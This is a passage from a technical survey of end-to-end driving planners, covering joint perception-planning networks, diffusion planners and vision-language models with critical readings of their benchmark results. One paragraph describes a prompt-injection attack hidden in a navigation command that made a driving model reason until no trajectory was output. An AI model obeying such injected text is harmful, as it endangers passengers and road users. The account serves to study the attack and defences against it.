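Mustafa and colleagues measured the danger on a motorway-style on-ramp with one approaching car. Three planners that predicted responses to the ego vehicle's plans, but handled the uncertainty in those responses less fully, collided in 3, 4 and 5 of their 20 runs each, respectively. Predict-then-plan collided in 2 of 20. The full version of their planner had no collisions, though 20 runs cannot rule out a true collision rate of up to about 14%. It weighs several possible responses at each future moment, so it estimates a lower risk for a plan that edges forward and soon reveals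 whether the other driver will yield than for one that commits at once.

In logs, this failure appears as generated neighbouring vehicles braking earlier or harder than the real ones did. Developers can check for it by recording the generated and real braking after every merge, and by testing with simulated drivers who refuse to give way.

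## Bringing perception into the same network

Diffusion Planner and CoPlanner receive the true positions of other road users from nuPlan. On a real street, the car has to estimate those positions from its cameras and lidar, and its mistakes affect the plan. Many developers therefore train perception and planning in one network. In every design, perception affects the plan, so the car can slow down for a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van. In some designs, the plan also affects perception. For instance, the network may draw more detail from the part of the image that shows where the car is about to drive.

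### Perception before planning, or alongside it

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces UniAD, which runs the tasks in sequence. UniAD first turns the camera images into a BEV grid. Four transformer modules then track the road users, map the lanes and crossings, forecast the motion of all road users together, and predict which grid cells will be occupied. The planner takes a query for the ego vehicle, adds the route command, attends to the BEV grid and outputs waypoints. During driving, an optimiser shifts these waypoints away from cells predicted to be occupied.

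UniAD passes queries between its modules instead of finished bounding boxes. A query can hold more information about a pedestrian than a type and a position, so later modules can partly make up for an early mistake. But UniAD forwards only the queries it classifies as valid road users, so weak evidence can still be lost, as in a modular system. The plan influences perception only during training, when the planning error is used to adjust the earlier modules.

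A chain like this is hard to train. *DriveTransformer* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2025) describes how UniAD's training starts with the BEV network, continues with tracking and mapping, and only then adds motion forecasts and the planner. If all the modules started together, inaccurate outputs from the earlier ones would disrupt the later ones and training would collapse. The training targets also need adjusting, because a forecast that starts from a badly detected position and joins the recorded path may contain an impossible swerve. Hu and colleagues therefore smooth the recorded path to fit the detected starting point.

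VAD keeps the same order but represents the scene as vectors, such as lane lines and box outlines, instead of dense grids. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes VAD's higher speed to this change. VAD takes about 220 ms per frame, compared with about 560 ms for UniAD.

TransFuser and PARA-Drive run the tasks in parallel. TransFuser merges camera and lidar data into shared features, and separate output layers turn these into perception results and a plan. PARA-Drive likewise has separate outputs for mapping, motion forecasts, occupancy and planning, a layout that *AutoMoT* (2026) calls fully parallel. No task depends on another's output, which makes training more stable, and a developer can switch off the perception outputs in the car to save time. But nothing keeps the outputs consistent, so the network can detect a pedestrian in the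 road and still plan a path through the same spot.

### One decoder for all queries

DriveTransformer has no BEV grid and no fixed order of tasks. In each decoder layer, the queries for road users, map elements and the ego vehicle attend to the image features, to one another, and to the strongest queries from earlier frames, corrected for the car's own movement. Attention between queries lets the car's plan and a pedestrian's query affect each other. Because each query has direct access to the image features, it depends less on another task's early mistakes, so Jia and colleagues can train the whole network in one stage.

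Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiP-AD* that an ego query with access to every image patch does not easily pick out the useful ones. Their decoder uses 900 queries for road users, 100 for map elements and 480 for the plan. The planning queries represent 48 candidate manoeuvres in 10 formats each. The formats place waypoints at fixed distances, at fixed times, or at fixed times within a set speed range. Each planning query projects its waypoints into the camera images and samples features around them. For example, a query for passing a van samples features near the van's far end, where a pedestrian might be waiting.

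Distance also limits the attention between perception queries. The weights are

$$\text{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{C}} - \tau D\right),$$

where $QK^\top$ measures how well two queries match, $C$ is their length, $D$ is the distance between the two objects and $\tau$ is a learned factor. If $\tau$ is 0.1 per metre, an object 20 m farther away than an equally good match gets $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of its weight. Planning queries have no such limit.

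*Perception in Plan* (2025) integrates perception and planning even more closely. Its model plans one waypoint at a time and, at each step, perceives the area around a preset trajectory.

### One denoising process for objects, map and plan

HiP-AD regresses its boxes, map and plan, and DiffusionDrive applies diffusion only to the plan. In UniTeD, which comes from the same company as HiP-AD, Nullmax, Zhao and colleagues denoise all three together. The process has six steps:

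1. UniTeD starts from 900 preset object boxes, 100 preset map lines and 24 preset ego trajectories.
2. It adds noise of the same level to all 1,024 anchors, on the shortened schedule that DiffusionDrive introduced. In training, the decoder therefore learns to plan while its boxes and lanes are still uncertain, and to detect objects while the plan is.
3. It turns each noisy anchor into a query and passes the queries through six decoder layers. In each layer, the queries attend to past frames, then to one another, and then to image features around their own positions.
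4. It outputs a clean guess and a confidence for every anchor.
5. It keeps the confident guesses and replaces the others with their original anchors plus fresh noise.
6. It repeats steps 3 and 4 at a lower noise level and outputs the trajectory with the highest score.

Past frames cause a difficulty that regression networks do not have. Training draws a noise level at random for each frame, so a stored query from half a second ago may come from a much noisier input than the current one. A small network receives the old noise level, its difference from the current one and the number of frames between them. From these it computes a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for each stored query $Q$:

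$$\tilde Q = (1+\gamma)\odot \text{LayerNorm}(Q) + \beta .$$

Using stored queries without this correction raised PDMS from 89.0 to 89.4, and the correction raised it to 90.2.

Step 5 addresses a problem Zou and colleagues found in DiffusionDrive, where anchors far from the recorded drive get no feedback in training. In UniTeD, boxes and map lines that match nothing real also get no feedback. Such anchors may drift anywhere, which would give the second denoising step an input unlike any in training. UniTeD therefore resets each anchor whose confidence is below a threshold, 0.45 for map elements and 0.30 for everything else.

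This replacement raises PDMS from 88.2 to 90.2, but most of the gain offsets a loss caused by the second denoising step. UniTeD scores 89.6 with a single step, where there is nothing to replace. Adding a second step lowers the score by 1.3 points without replacement and raises it by 0.7 with replacement. The second step adds about 60 ms on a desktop graphics card because it repeats perception as well as planning. Zhao and colleagues also seem to have chosen the threshold on the same test they use for their headline score. Of the four values they tried for planning, 0.30 scored best, and the other two non-zero values scored 89.7 and 89.9.

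### What sharing and diffusion each contribute

Zhao and colleagues list these scores. Every PDMS comes from a planner with a ResNet-34 image network, and every Bench2Drive score comes from a model trained on the benchmark's standard 200,000 frames.

| Model | Layout | PDMS on navtest | Driving Score on Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | In sequence | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| VAD | In sequence | – | 42.2 |
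| TransFuser | In parallel | 84.0 | – |
| PARA-Drive | In parallel | 84.0 | – |
| DriveTransformer | One decoder | – | 63.5 |
| HiP-AD | One decoder | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| UniTeD | One denoising process | 90.2 | 87.3 |

The layout does not explain all of these differences. DriveTransformer and HiP-AD both use one decoder, but their Bench2Drive scores differ by 23 points. TF++, a later version of TransFuser, scores 84.2 on the same benchmark with 500,000 training frames.

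Tang and colleagues tested the layout more directly, on a quarter of the Bench2Drive routes. They built a version of HiP-AD that finishes perception before it starts planning. It scored 73.2 and completed 25 of 55 routes successfully, while the shared decoder scored 88.3 and completed 40. That gap is too large to be chance, but other design choices affected the score more. With plain waypoints at fixed times instead of the 10 formats, the shared decoder scored only 49.7. Also removing the image sampling around waypoints lowered the score to 41.3.

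For UniTeD, Zhao and colleagues varied the layout and the use of diffusion separately:

| Decoder | Perception | Planner | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Regression | Regression | 84.1 |
| Separate | Regression | Diffusion | 86.7 |
| Shared | Regression | Regression | 88.5 |
| Shared | Regression | Diffusion | 89.5 |
| Shared | Diffusion | Diffusion | 90.2 |

The gain from each change depends on the order in which they are made. Starting from the first row, sharing the decoder adds 4.4 points and diffusion then adds 1.7. In the other order, a diffusion planner adds 2.6, sharing adds 2.8, and diffusion in perception adds 0.7. Averaged over the two orders, sharing accounts for 3.6 of the 6.1 points and diffusion for 2.5.

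The table has no error bars. If scores vary between training runs as much as they did for the planner in *NAVSIM*, the difference between two equally good models has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The 0.7-point gain from diffusion in perception is smaller than that, and the 1.0-point gain from a diffusion planner in a shared decoder is barely larger. Without anchor replacement, the full diffusion model scores 88.2, slightly below the shared regression model.

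The two separate rows are also doubtful. In the row with the diffusion planner, all five subscores match the paper's own figures for Hydra-MDP++, a planner without diffusion. The subscores in the first row match a mixture of UniAD's and TransFuser's. If Zhao and colleagues took these rows from published models, part of the gain attributed to sharing comes from other differences between the models. Tang and colleagues' test on Bench2Drive is therefore better evidence for a shared decoder than this table.

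The small effect of diffusion may be partly due to how little noise UniTeD uses. When driving, it adds only 8 of 1,000 steps of noise to its anchors. Under the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.04, compared with 1 for pure noise, so UniTeD is closer to correcting anchors than to generating a scene from scratch.

### Perception scores

Joint training is only useful for inspection if the perception outputs are good. Zhao and colleagues compared these outputs on the nuScenes validation set with those of HiP-AD and SparseDrive, an earlier network that also uses queries instead of a BEV grid.

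| Task and measure | SparseDrive | HiP-AD | UniTeD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, mean average precision | 0.418 | 0.424 | 0.424 |
| Detection, nuScenes score (adds errors in position, size, heading and speed) | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.537 |
| Map elements, mean average precision | 0.551 | 0.571 | 0.596 |
| Tracking accuracy (AMOTA) | 0.386 | 0.406 | 0.419 |
| Motion forecast, average error of the best guess (m, lower is better) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

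Denoising helped most with map elements and hardly changed detection. Lanes continue behind obstacles in predictable ways, which may be why a generative model fills them in better. Zhao and colleagues show scenes in which UniTeD detects a partly hidden road user that a regression version misses. UniTeD's detection precision is the same as HiP-AD's, so such cases are either too few to affect the average or offset by mistakes elsewhere.

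### Conflicts between tasks

Every loss contributes a gradient to the shared weights, and these gradients can conflict. Suppose a network has two shared weights. The planning loss has the gradient (1, 0), and the detection loss has the larger gradient (−2, 1). The gradients sum to (−1, 1), so a small training step moves the weights in the opposite direction, (1, −1). This reduces the detection loss but increases the planning loss, which rises with the first weight.

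Most developers handle this by weighting the losses by hand. *DriveMamba* (2026), another shared decoder trained in one stage, adjusts the weights until all losses have a similar magnitude. UniTeD multiplies the error in map coordinates by 10 and the error in other road users' motion by 0.2. *V2X-WAM* (2026) trains its planner together with dense forecasts of future occupancy. It multiplies the gradients that pass between the tasks by a factor $\alpha$ so that the forecasting losses don't dominate. In the example, multiplying the detection gradient by a factor between 0.4 and 0.5 reduces both losses. A smaller factor harms detection and a larger one harms planning.

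The PCGrad method removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. The gradients become (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1), and a step against their sum reduces both losses. Seo, Jeon and colleagues tested PCGrad on a model for robots that move through crowds in *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026). PCGrad gave good plans, but its forecasts of pedestrians were off by 0.67 m on average, compared with 0.60 m for their own method.

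Seo and colleagues instead give each task its own part of the shared network. Training alternates between planning and prediction. They assign each task the free weights with the largest gradients and keep the other task from updating them. They then merge only the largest changes from both tasks into one model. To test whether overlap hurts performance, they forced the tasks to share 30% of these weights. The planning error rose from 0.42 to 0.48 m and the prediction error from 0.59 to 0.65 m.

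This evidence comes from small networks. When Seo and colleagues widened the network, the overlap between the weights most important to each task fell from about 42% to 34%, so conflicts between tasks may be weaker in a larger driving network. They also applied the method to HiP-AD, with perception and planning as the two tasks. Its Driving Score on Dev10, a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, rose from 85.9 to 86.6, but this gain is far smaller than the variation between runs. Route completion rose more, from 90.6% to 96.0%, and detection precision improved slightly. Separating the weights therefore did no visible harm, but the test is too small to show that conflicts limit HiP-AD's performance.

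The other solution is to train perception first, which DiffE2E needed to drive well. *DRIFT* (2026) builds its planner on pretrained scene features, and DriveZero pretrains perception and action separately. These results only partly conflict with the single-stage training of DriveTransformer and UniTeD, because DiffE2E's decoder relies on perception features that are still poor early in training. UniTeD's ablations do not include a staged version, so the effect of staged training on it is unknown.

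### Losing the inspectable interface

*MOJITO* has no perception outputs. It uses three 12-layer transformers, one for camera images, one for lidar points and one for the noisy trajectory, and the tokens from all three attend to one another in every layer. It is trained only on recorded trajectories, so it needs no labelled boxes or lanes. MOJITO reaches a PDMS of 88.9 with 127 million parameters and no anchors.

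MOJITO's ablation isolates the effect of the plan on perception by letting the trajectory tokens attend to the sensor tokens but not the reverse. PDMS falls by 3.2 points to 85.7, which supports two-way exchange, although this result also lacks error bars. Joint attention also takes more time. MOJITO needs 188 ms per plan on an H200, a data-centre chip, where DiffusionDrive needs 123 ms.

After a near miss with the pedestrian, MOJITO's log would contain a trajectory and attention maps, but no box to show whether the network had detected anyone. Attention maps are poor evidence, since the planner that ran a red light had given that light heavy weight. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* describes the outputs trained with perception losses as indispensable for diagnosing failures. Guan and colleagues recommend deciding which interfaces must stay stable, such as occupancy, lane layout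 or candidate trajectories, and training the rest of the network freely around them. DrivoR, the planner in *Driving on Registers*, instead predicts separate scores for the safety, comfort and efficiency of each candidate trajectory, so an engineer can see whether the planner underestimated a risk, but not which object it missed.

UniTeD and HiP-AD output boxes for detected objects, but the plan can influence them. In a shared decoder, planning queries that favour pulling out may weaken a pedestrian's query, so that the network outputs no box for the pedestrian and plans without caution. The log would then contain a plan and a scene that are consistent but both wrong. An engineer can look for this by replaying the recording with the planning queries masked. If the pedestrian's box appears only then, the plan probably suppressed it. This test is crude because the network never trained without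 those queries. A separately trained detector whose output the planner cannot alter gives a more reliable check but requires extra computing in the car.

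## Adding a pretrained vision-language model

The planners described so far learned about traffic almost entirely from driving logs. Developers add a vision-language model (VLM) hoping that its pretraining will help the car recognise rare objects, such as a mattress in the road, and read temporary notices. They also hope it will help the car understand a police officer waving cars through a red light and apply common sense, such as recognising that a ladder hanging loose from a van may fall.

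Pretraining alone does not teach a model to drive. *dVLM-AD* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists nuScenes results for general VLMs without any driving training. GPT-4o's average distance from the human path was 1.07 m and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 1.56 m, while a small network that received no images reached 0.35 m. Distance on nuScenes is a weak test, but errors this large suggest that a model can describe a street well and still place its waypoints badly. *Planning in the Backbone* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that a VLM's general competence poorly predicts the performance of a controller built on it. Developers therefore train the VLM further on driving data and must choose how to get a trajectory out of it.

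### Four ways to get a trajectory

EMMA, which Waymo presented in 2024, outputs its waypoints as text. This needs no new network parts, and the model can write an explanation before the numbers. But the output is long. A waypoint written as (1.23,0.00) has 11 characters, so if each character is a token, a plan of 64 waypoints takes about 700 tokens. At 1.75 ms per token, the speed that NVIDIA measured on a workstation card for *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), that takes 1.2 s. The text is also not guaranteed to be a usable plan. *ViLaD* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that three VLMs without driving training failed on 4% to 24% of nuScenes scenes. Fine-tuning cut the failure rate of two of them to below 0.1% but raised the third's to 55%.

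Discrete action tokens shorten the output. The developer divides the range of each quantity, such as acceleration, into bins and adds one token per bin to the model's vocabulary. Alpamayo-R1 needs 128 such tokens for a plan, and generating them would still take over 200 ms. The bins also limit precision. NVIDIA trained two models of the same size on the same data, one to output a plan as six compressed tokens and the other to generate it by flow matching. Accelerations were comfortable in 44% of the first model's plans and 97% of the second's.

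An action expert is a smaller network attached to the VLM that generates the trajectory, usually by flow matching. It is fast and produces smooth trajectories, but developers have to train a second network. Lu and colleagues also point out that planning starts only after the VLM has finished processing the scene. Ma and colleagues object that the text and the trajectory are linked only implicitly, since nothing in the architecture makes the expert follow the text.

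The fourth option keeps a fast planner and adds a slower VLM to guide it. In DriveVLM (2024), the VLM occasionally proposes a rough trajectory, and a conventional planner refines it many times a second. In Senna (2024), the VLM outputs a decision in words, such as slowing down in the current lane, and an end-to-end network turns it into waypoints. The car can keep driving when the VLM is late, but the VLM's output is out of date when it arrives. If the VLM takes 1 s, a car travelling at 8 m/s has moved 8 m. A short verbal decision also loses information, as the interfaces of a modular system do. For example, "slow down" leaves out how close the pedestrian is.

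### Alpamayo-R1, from images to controls

Alpamayo-R1 uses an action expert. NVIDIA started from Cosmos-Reason, a VLM it had trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world, and added 100,000 driving samples labelled with key objects and reasons for the next action.

The inputs are camera images from several moments, the car's recent motion and, optionally, text such as a navigation instruction. NVIDIA's experiments used two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. The released version takes four frames from each of four cameras, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a page on the model family last updated in August 2026. The vision encoder turns a 448 × 280 pixel image into 160 tokens, one for each 28 × 28 pixel square. The VLM processes all the tokens and writes a short reason for what the car should do.

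The plan consists of 64 steps of 0.1 s, each with an acceleration $a^i$ and a curvature $\kappa^i$, which is 1 divided by the turning radius. A simple model of a moving vehicle turns these into speed $v$ and heading $\theta$, with $\Delta T = 0.1$ s:

$$v^{i+1} = v^i + \Delta T\,a^i, \qquad \theta^{i+1} = \theta^i + \Delta T\,\kappa^i v^i + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta T^2\,\kappa^i a^i .$$

Each new position follows from the average of the velocities before and after the step. At a steady 8 m/s on a circle of 100 m radius (a curvature of 0.01 per metre), the heading changes by 0.008 radians per step. After 1 s the car has turned 4.6° and moved 0.32 m sideways.

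NVIDIA chose controls because sensor noise in recorded positions often hindered training. But as with velocities, lasting errors build up. If every acceleration is 0.1 m/s² too high, the car is about 2 m too far forward after 6.4 s.

The action expert generates these controls from the VLM's internal state. For every token in every layer, a transformer computes a key and a value, the vectors that other tokens use to find it and to take up its content. The expert's own tokens represent the noisy controls and attend to the VLM's stored keys and values for the images, the past motion and the written reason. Write $\mathbf{a}$ for the recorded controls, $\epsilon$ for random noise, $\mathbf{a}_t$ for their mixture at time $t$, $o$ for the observations and $r$ for the reason. The loss is the usual flow-matching loss, with the observations and the reason as extra inputs:

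$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\Theta(\mathbf{a}_t, o, r) - (\mathbf{a}-\epsilon)\big\|^2 .$$

At driving time the expert starts from noise and takes five or ten steps. NVIDIA blocks the expert's gradients from reaching the VLM, so to teach the VLM driving, it also trains the VLM to output the plan as 128 discrete tokens after the reason. The car never uses these tokens.

### Reasons that may not cite the future

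To teach the VLM to give reasons for its actions, NVIDIA built Chain of Causation, a dataset of 700,000 video segments. NVIDIA identifies three faults in earlier datasets. Some explanations, such as a warning to be careful, are too vague to match any specific action. Others mention things that did not influence the driver, such as sunny weather. The most damaging fault is that annotators who had watched the whole clip cited events that had not yet happened when the driver acted.

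Chain of Causation prevents this in two ways. First, annotators must choose the driving decision from a closed list, with at most one decision about speed and one about steering per clip. The list has seven speed decisions, such as following the vehicle ahead, yielding to someone with right of way or stopping at a red light, and eight steering decisions, such as keeping the lane, shifting within it to pass an obstacle or aborting a manoeuvre. Second, the annotators work in two stages. They first watch only the 2 s before a chosen moment, usually half a second before the driver reacts, and mark whatever could influence the decision. Then they watch the next 6 s, pick the first decision the driver took, and write a reason that uses only what they marked in the first stage.

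If the car slows down behind the parked van two seconds before the half-hidden pedestrian steps into the road, an annotator can write that the car yields because a pedestrian is standing at the end of the van, but not that it yields because the pedestrian steps out. A model trained on the second explanation would learn to report a movement that its images do not show. Under the guidelines, annotators should also give the nearest cause, so a car that is third in a queue stops for the car in front of it and not for the red light.

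People labelled or checked about a tenth of the data, and large models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. NVIDIA reports that the structured reasons scored 133% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5 also did the scoring and agreed with human judges 92% of the time, but it may still give higher scores to explanations that resemble its own.

### What the reasons added

NVIDIA fine-tuned three versions of the same pretrained model on the same clips. One learned to output only trajectories. Before giving a trajectory, the second named basic movements, such as gentle braking or steering left, and the third wrote a Chain of Causation reason. The table gives the average distance in metres, over 6 s, between the human driver's path and the closest of six generated trajectories.

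| Model and test | Trajectory only | Movements named | Reason written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, no route given | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| 3 billion parameters, no route given | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, route given | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Same model, hard scenes | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

The 12% improvement that NVIDIA reports comes from the last row. About half of that gain comes from naming the movement without giving a reason for it, and for the larger model the share is almost three quarters. The measure also overstates the model's performance, because it takes the best of six trajectories and the car can drive only one.

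With reasons, the car left the road in 11% of AlpaSim scenes instead of 17%, a fall of 35%, and had a close encounter in 3% instead of 4%. *LLM Info* assigns the 35% to close encounters, which does not match the paper's own figures. The test had only 75 scenes, so the car left the road in about 8 instead of 13, and the fall in close encounters is a single scene. NVIDIA gives spreads of ±3 and ±2 points, which makes the off-road gap about 1.7 standard deviations. The average distance between off-road events or close encounters rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km, but it hardly changed (0.86 and 0.87 km) when NVIDIA counted only encounters that were the car's fault. As in the AlpaSim challenge, other traffic did not react to the car.

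The comparison is fair in that all three versions had the same data and size, but it does not show whether the model has to generate the reason while driving. Learning to explain may improve the VLM's internal state during training. The model could then skip generating the text, which takes 70 of the 99 ms that Alpamayo-R1 needs per plan. To test this, a developer would have to train a model with reasons and run it without them.

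### Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super

NVIDIA renamed the model Alpamayo 1 in January 2026 and has released two successors. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) dates version 1.5 to March 2026. It has a newer backbone and a stage of RL, accepts navigation instructions and varying numbers of cameras, and can answer questions. Alpamayo 2 Super, which followed in August, combines a 32-billion-parameter VLM with an action expert of about 2 billion parameters and takes up to seven cameras. The scores are NVIDIA's own:

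| | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 10 billion | 34 billion |
| Distance to human path, best of six, hard scenes (m) | 1.22 | 0.916 | 0.911 |
| AlpaSim score, 913 scenes | 0.73 | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |
| LingoQA, questions about driving scenes | – | 74.2 | 79.2 |
| Reasoning benchmark | – | 0.414 | 0.433 |

Version 1.5 drives much better than version 1 at the same size. Alpamayo 2 Super is more than three times as large as version 1.5 and answers questions better, but its trajectories are only 5 mm closer to the human path, and its lead in AlpaSim is within the margin of error. NVIDIA also lists GPT-5.5, a general model, at 0.502 on the reasoning benchmark, ahead of both. Better reasoning scores have therefore not led to much better driving so far.

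NVIDIA describes these as teacher models that run in a data centre, where developers use them to label clips, evaluate smaller models or train a compact model for the car.

Lu and colleagues, at the carmaker Dongfeng and Wuhan University, reused the VLM inside Alpamayo 1.5 but dropped its action expert. Their DiffAdapterVLA denoises the trajectory in the VLM's last layers. The early layers process the images and route once. The noisy trajectory tokens then join the others for the remaining layers, and a small added network, called an adapter, corrects the trajectory tokens after each of these layers. Each of the five denoising steps runs only these later layers. Lu and colleagues leave the VLM unchanged and train only the adapters and a few other small parts, which takes much less compute than training a separate expert with 2 billion parameters.

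DiffAdapterVLA uses one-way attention, so the trajectory tokens receive information from the scene but do not alter its representation. This protects the pretrained layers from noise that was absent from their training. It may also reduce quality, as the same restriction did in MOJITO. DiffAdapterVLA also predicts the noise, the option that performed worst in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. It clips each estimate of the clean trajectory, which should limit the very large errors that noise prediction causes in the early steps.

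### Filling in blanks instead of writing left to right

A VLM normally writes one token after another and cannot go back. If the fifth waypoint turns out to lie on the pavement, the fourth is already fixed. Masked diffusion, also called discrete diffusion, removes this restriction. It replaces random noise with blanks. Training hides a random subset of the tokens $y$ and asks the network for the originals:

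$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid \tilde y, c\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde y$ is the sequence with blanks and $c$ the scene. To generate a plan, the network starts with blanks only, predicts all the tokens at once, keeps those it is most confident about and repeats. The number of passes no longer depends on the length of the plan.

Filling many blanks at once can make a plan inconsistent, as Cui and colleagues explain, because the network chooses each token in a pass independently of the others. Suppose two neighbouring waypoints beside the crate in the middle of the street are still blank. Both should be 2 m to the left or both 2 m to the right. If the network fills them in the same pass, each goes left or right with equal probability, and half of the plans jump 4 m from one side to the other. If it fills one first, it then places the other on the same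 side. In *Discrete Diffusion for Reflective Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) got the best scores with five passes and lower scores with more.

Their model, ReflectDrive, also uses the blanks to repair unsafe plans:

1. It predicts where the trajectory might end and keeps three likely end points at least 0.9 m apart.
2. It fills in a complete trajectory for each end point, and a scoring program picks the best.
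3. The program checks the waypoints in order and stops at the first one that is unsafe.
4. It searches the nearby grid positions for a better one and fixes the waypoint there.
5. The model fills in the surrounding waypoints again so that they fit.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat up to ten times, though one to three are usually enough. Unlike guidance, this search needs no gradients.

| ReflectDrive on navtest | PDMS |
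|---|---|
| No end points, no repair | 84.8 |
| Three end points | 87.4 |
| Repair | 90.3 |
| Both | 91.1 |
| Both, with the true future motion of other road users | 94.7 |

The gain is real, but it is weak evidence for the value of the VLM. Li and colleagues took their scoring program from the benchmark, so the planner searches for plans that the test rewards. The program also needs the drivable area and the positions of other road users, which ReflectDrive does not output. In a car, a separate perception system would have to supply them. Without the scoring program, the model performs about as well as TransFuser, which has no language component.

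The repair also has typical failures. On narrow roads, it can alternate between plans that leave the road and plans that hit something. It sometimes corrects towards the wrong street because the score does not check the route.

*ReflectDrive-2* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) dropped the external program and trained the model to correct itself. The model first learned to restore recorded trajectories that had been shifted forwards, backwards or off their heading. With this training alone, editing its own plans raised its PDMS by at most 0.3 points. After RL that rewarded the edited plans, editing added 1.9 points, for a total of 91.0. This nearly matches ReflectDrive's score without access to the benchmark's scoring program at driving time. The published 94.8 comes from using the benchmark's score to pick the best of six plans.

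### Templates for text and trajectory

ReflectDrive fills in only waypoints, whereas dVLM-AD also fills in an explanation. dVLM-AD receives a template with slots for objects, explanation, behaviour and trajectory and fills them in together, so the explanation and trajectory can influence each other.

Ma and colleagues found a flaw in this method. The template reserved five blanks for the steering behaviour, and the model tended to use them all. As a result, 43% of its steering predictions were "right lane change", the longest phrase available. They added a special token that deletes the unused blanks after it, and the match between stated behaviour and trajectory rose from 36% to 80%.

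The template also makes the model harder to manipulate. Ma and colleagues hid instructions in the navigation command, telling the model to keep reasoning until it had no space left for a trajectory. This worked in 95% of attempts on a comparable model that generates text left to right, and never on dVLM-AD. Such attacks matter more now that models like Alpamayo 1.5 accept free text from users.

ViLaD, from Purdue University, keeps the brackets and commas in its output fixed and fills in only the numbers. After fine-tuning, it had an average error of 1.81 m on nuScenes with no failed outputs, compared with 2.07 m for the best fine-tuned left-to-right model. In a real car, it completed 96% of parking tasks but needed 0.96 s per decision, which is tolerable for parking but too slow for street driving.

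### Whether the stated reason drives the plan

Ma and colleagues show a scene in which their left-to-right model outputs "slow down" and then a trajectory with waypoints at 1.23, 2.45, 4.67, 8.09 and 12.80 m, half a second apart. On this trajectory, the car would accelerate from about 2.5 m/s to more than 9 m/s. An engineer who read only the text would expect the car to brake.

Several groups now measure how often text and trajectory agree. They use rules to convert the trajectory into a description, such as slowing down, and compare it with the text. After supervised training, Alpamayo-R1 scored 0.62 out of 1, where a mismatch in either speed or steering counts as zero. Rewarding good explanations during RL improved the explanations but lowered the agreement score to 0.53. The score no longer fell when NVIDIA also rewarded agreement.

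On WOD-E2E, dVLM-AD's match was 80%, compared with 73% for its left-to-right counterpart. Its speed match was higher (74% against 60%), while steering match was 86% for both. The two models were trained on the same driving data but had different base models, so masked diffusion may not account for all of the difference. Ma and colleagues also report a better rating for dVLM-AD's plans, 7.63 against 7.22, but another of their tables lists the left-to-right model at 7.42, which would roughly halve the gap.

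Agreement between the explanation and the trajectory does not show that the stated reason caused the plan. The model may derive the trajectory from the images and generate a matching explanation alongside it. dVLM-AD can do this more easily because it can adjust the explanation to fit the trajectory.

A better test is to change the text and see whether the plan changes. Ma and colleagues came close to this when they had the left-to-right model output the trajectory before the objects. Its rating fell only from 7.42 to 7.16, though its error after 5 s rose from 2.3 to 3.2 m. So the model could plan tolerably without the preceding text, and some of the loss may reflect an output order that was absent from its training.

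A stricter test would keep the images of the half-hidden pedestrian fixed and replace the reason "yield to the pedestrian" with "the road is clear". If the trajectory does not change, the text does not affect the plan and cannot help explain a crash. If the car speeds up, the text affects the plan, so a wrong sentence can cause an accident. Developers need to know which case applies before relying on the text for debugging or safety checks.

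### Whether language improves driving

The Alpamayo-R1 comparison tests the written reasons, but every version includes the VLM, so it cannot show what pretraining on language contributes. NVIDIA's other experiments do not isolate this either. A 7-billion-parameter backbone had an 11% lower error than a 0.5-billion-parameter one, but a larger network might do better regardless of pretraining. Increasing the driving data from 100,000 to 2 million clips cut the error by 14% with the same language model. Cosmos-Reason's extra training raised its LingoQA score to 66.2, compared with 62.2 for a general VLM of the same size, but LingoQA measures question answering rather than driving performance.

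Asking a model to reason step by step does not always help. Cui and colleagues compared four VLMs on nuScenes with and without such reasoning, before fine-tuning. Reasoning lowered the error of two models (from 3.24 to 2.98 m and from 3.00 to 2.92 m) and raised the error of the other two (from 2.46 to 2.81 m and from 2.45 to 2.71 m).

Models without a language part remain competitive on the common benchmarks. On nuScenes, VAD's average error is 0.37 m, compared with 0.40 m for DriveVLM and 0.41 m for dVLM-AD. On NAVSIM, the vision-language-action model AutoVLA scores close to DiffusionDrive and well below DrivoR. AutoVLA also came last in all three of Gao and colleagues' closed-loop comparisons. In AlpaSim, KE:SAI's small camera policy, py123d_garage, beats both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5.

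These benchmarks consist mostly of ordinary traffic, where common sense about a mattress on the road or a police officer directing traffic rarely matters. WOD-E2E focuses on rare situations, so it is a fairer test of whether language models help. Poutine, a VLA trained with RL, won Waymo's 2025 challenge on that dataset, which is the best evidence so far in favour of language models in rare situations. Among the other VLAs, scores fall in a narrow range, with dVLM-AD at 7.63, AutoVLA at 7.56 and a basic version of EMMA at 7.53. None of these results includes a comparison with an otherwise identical model without language pretraining.

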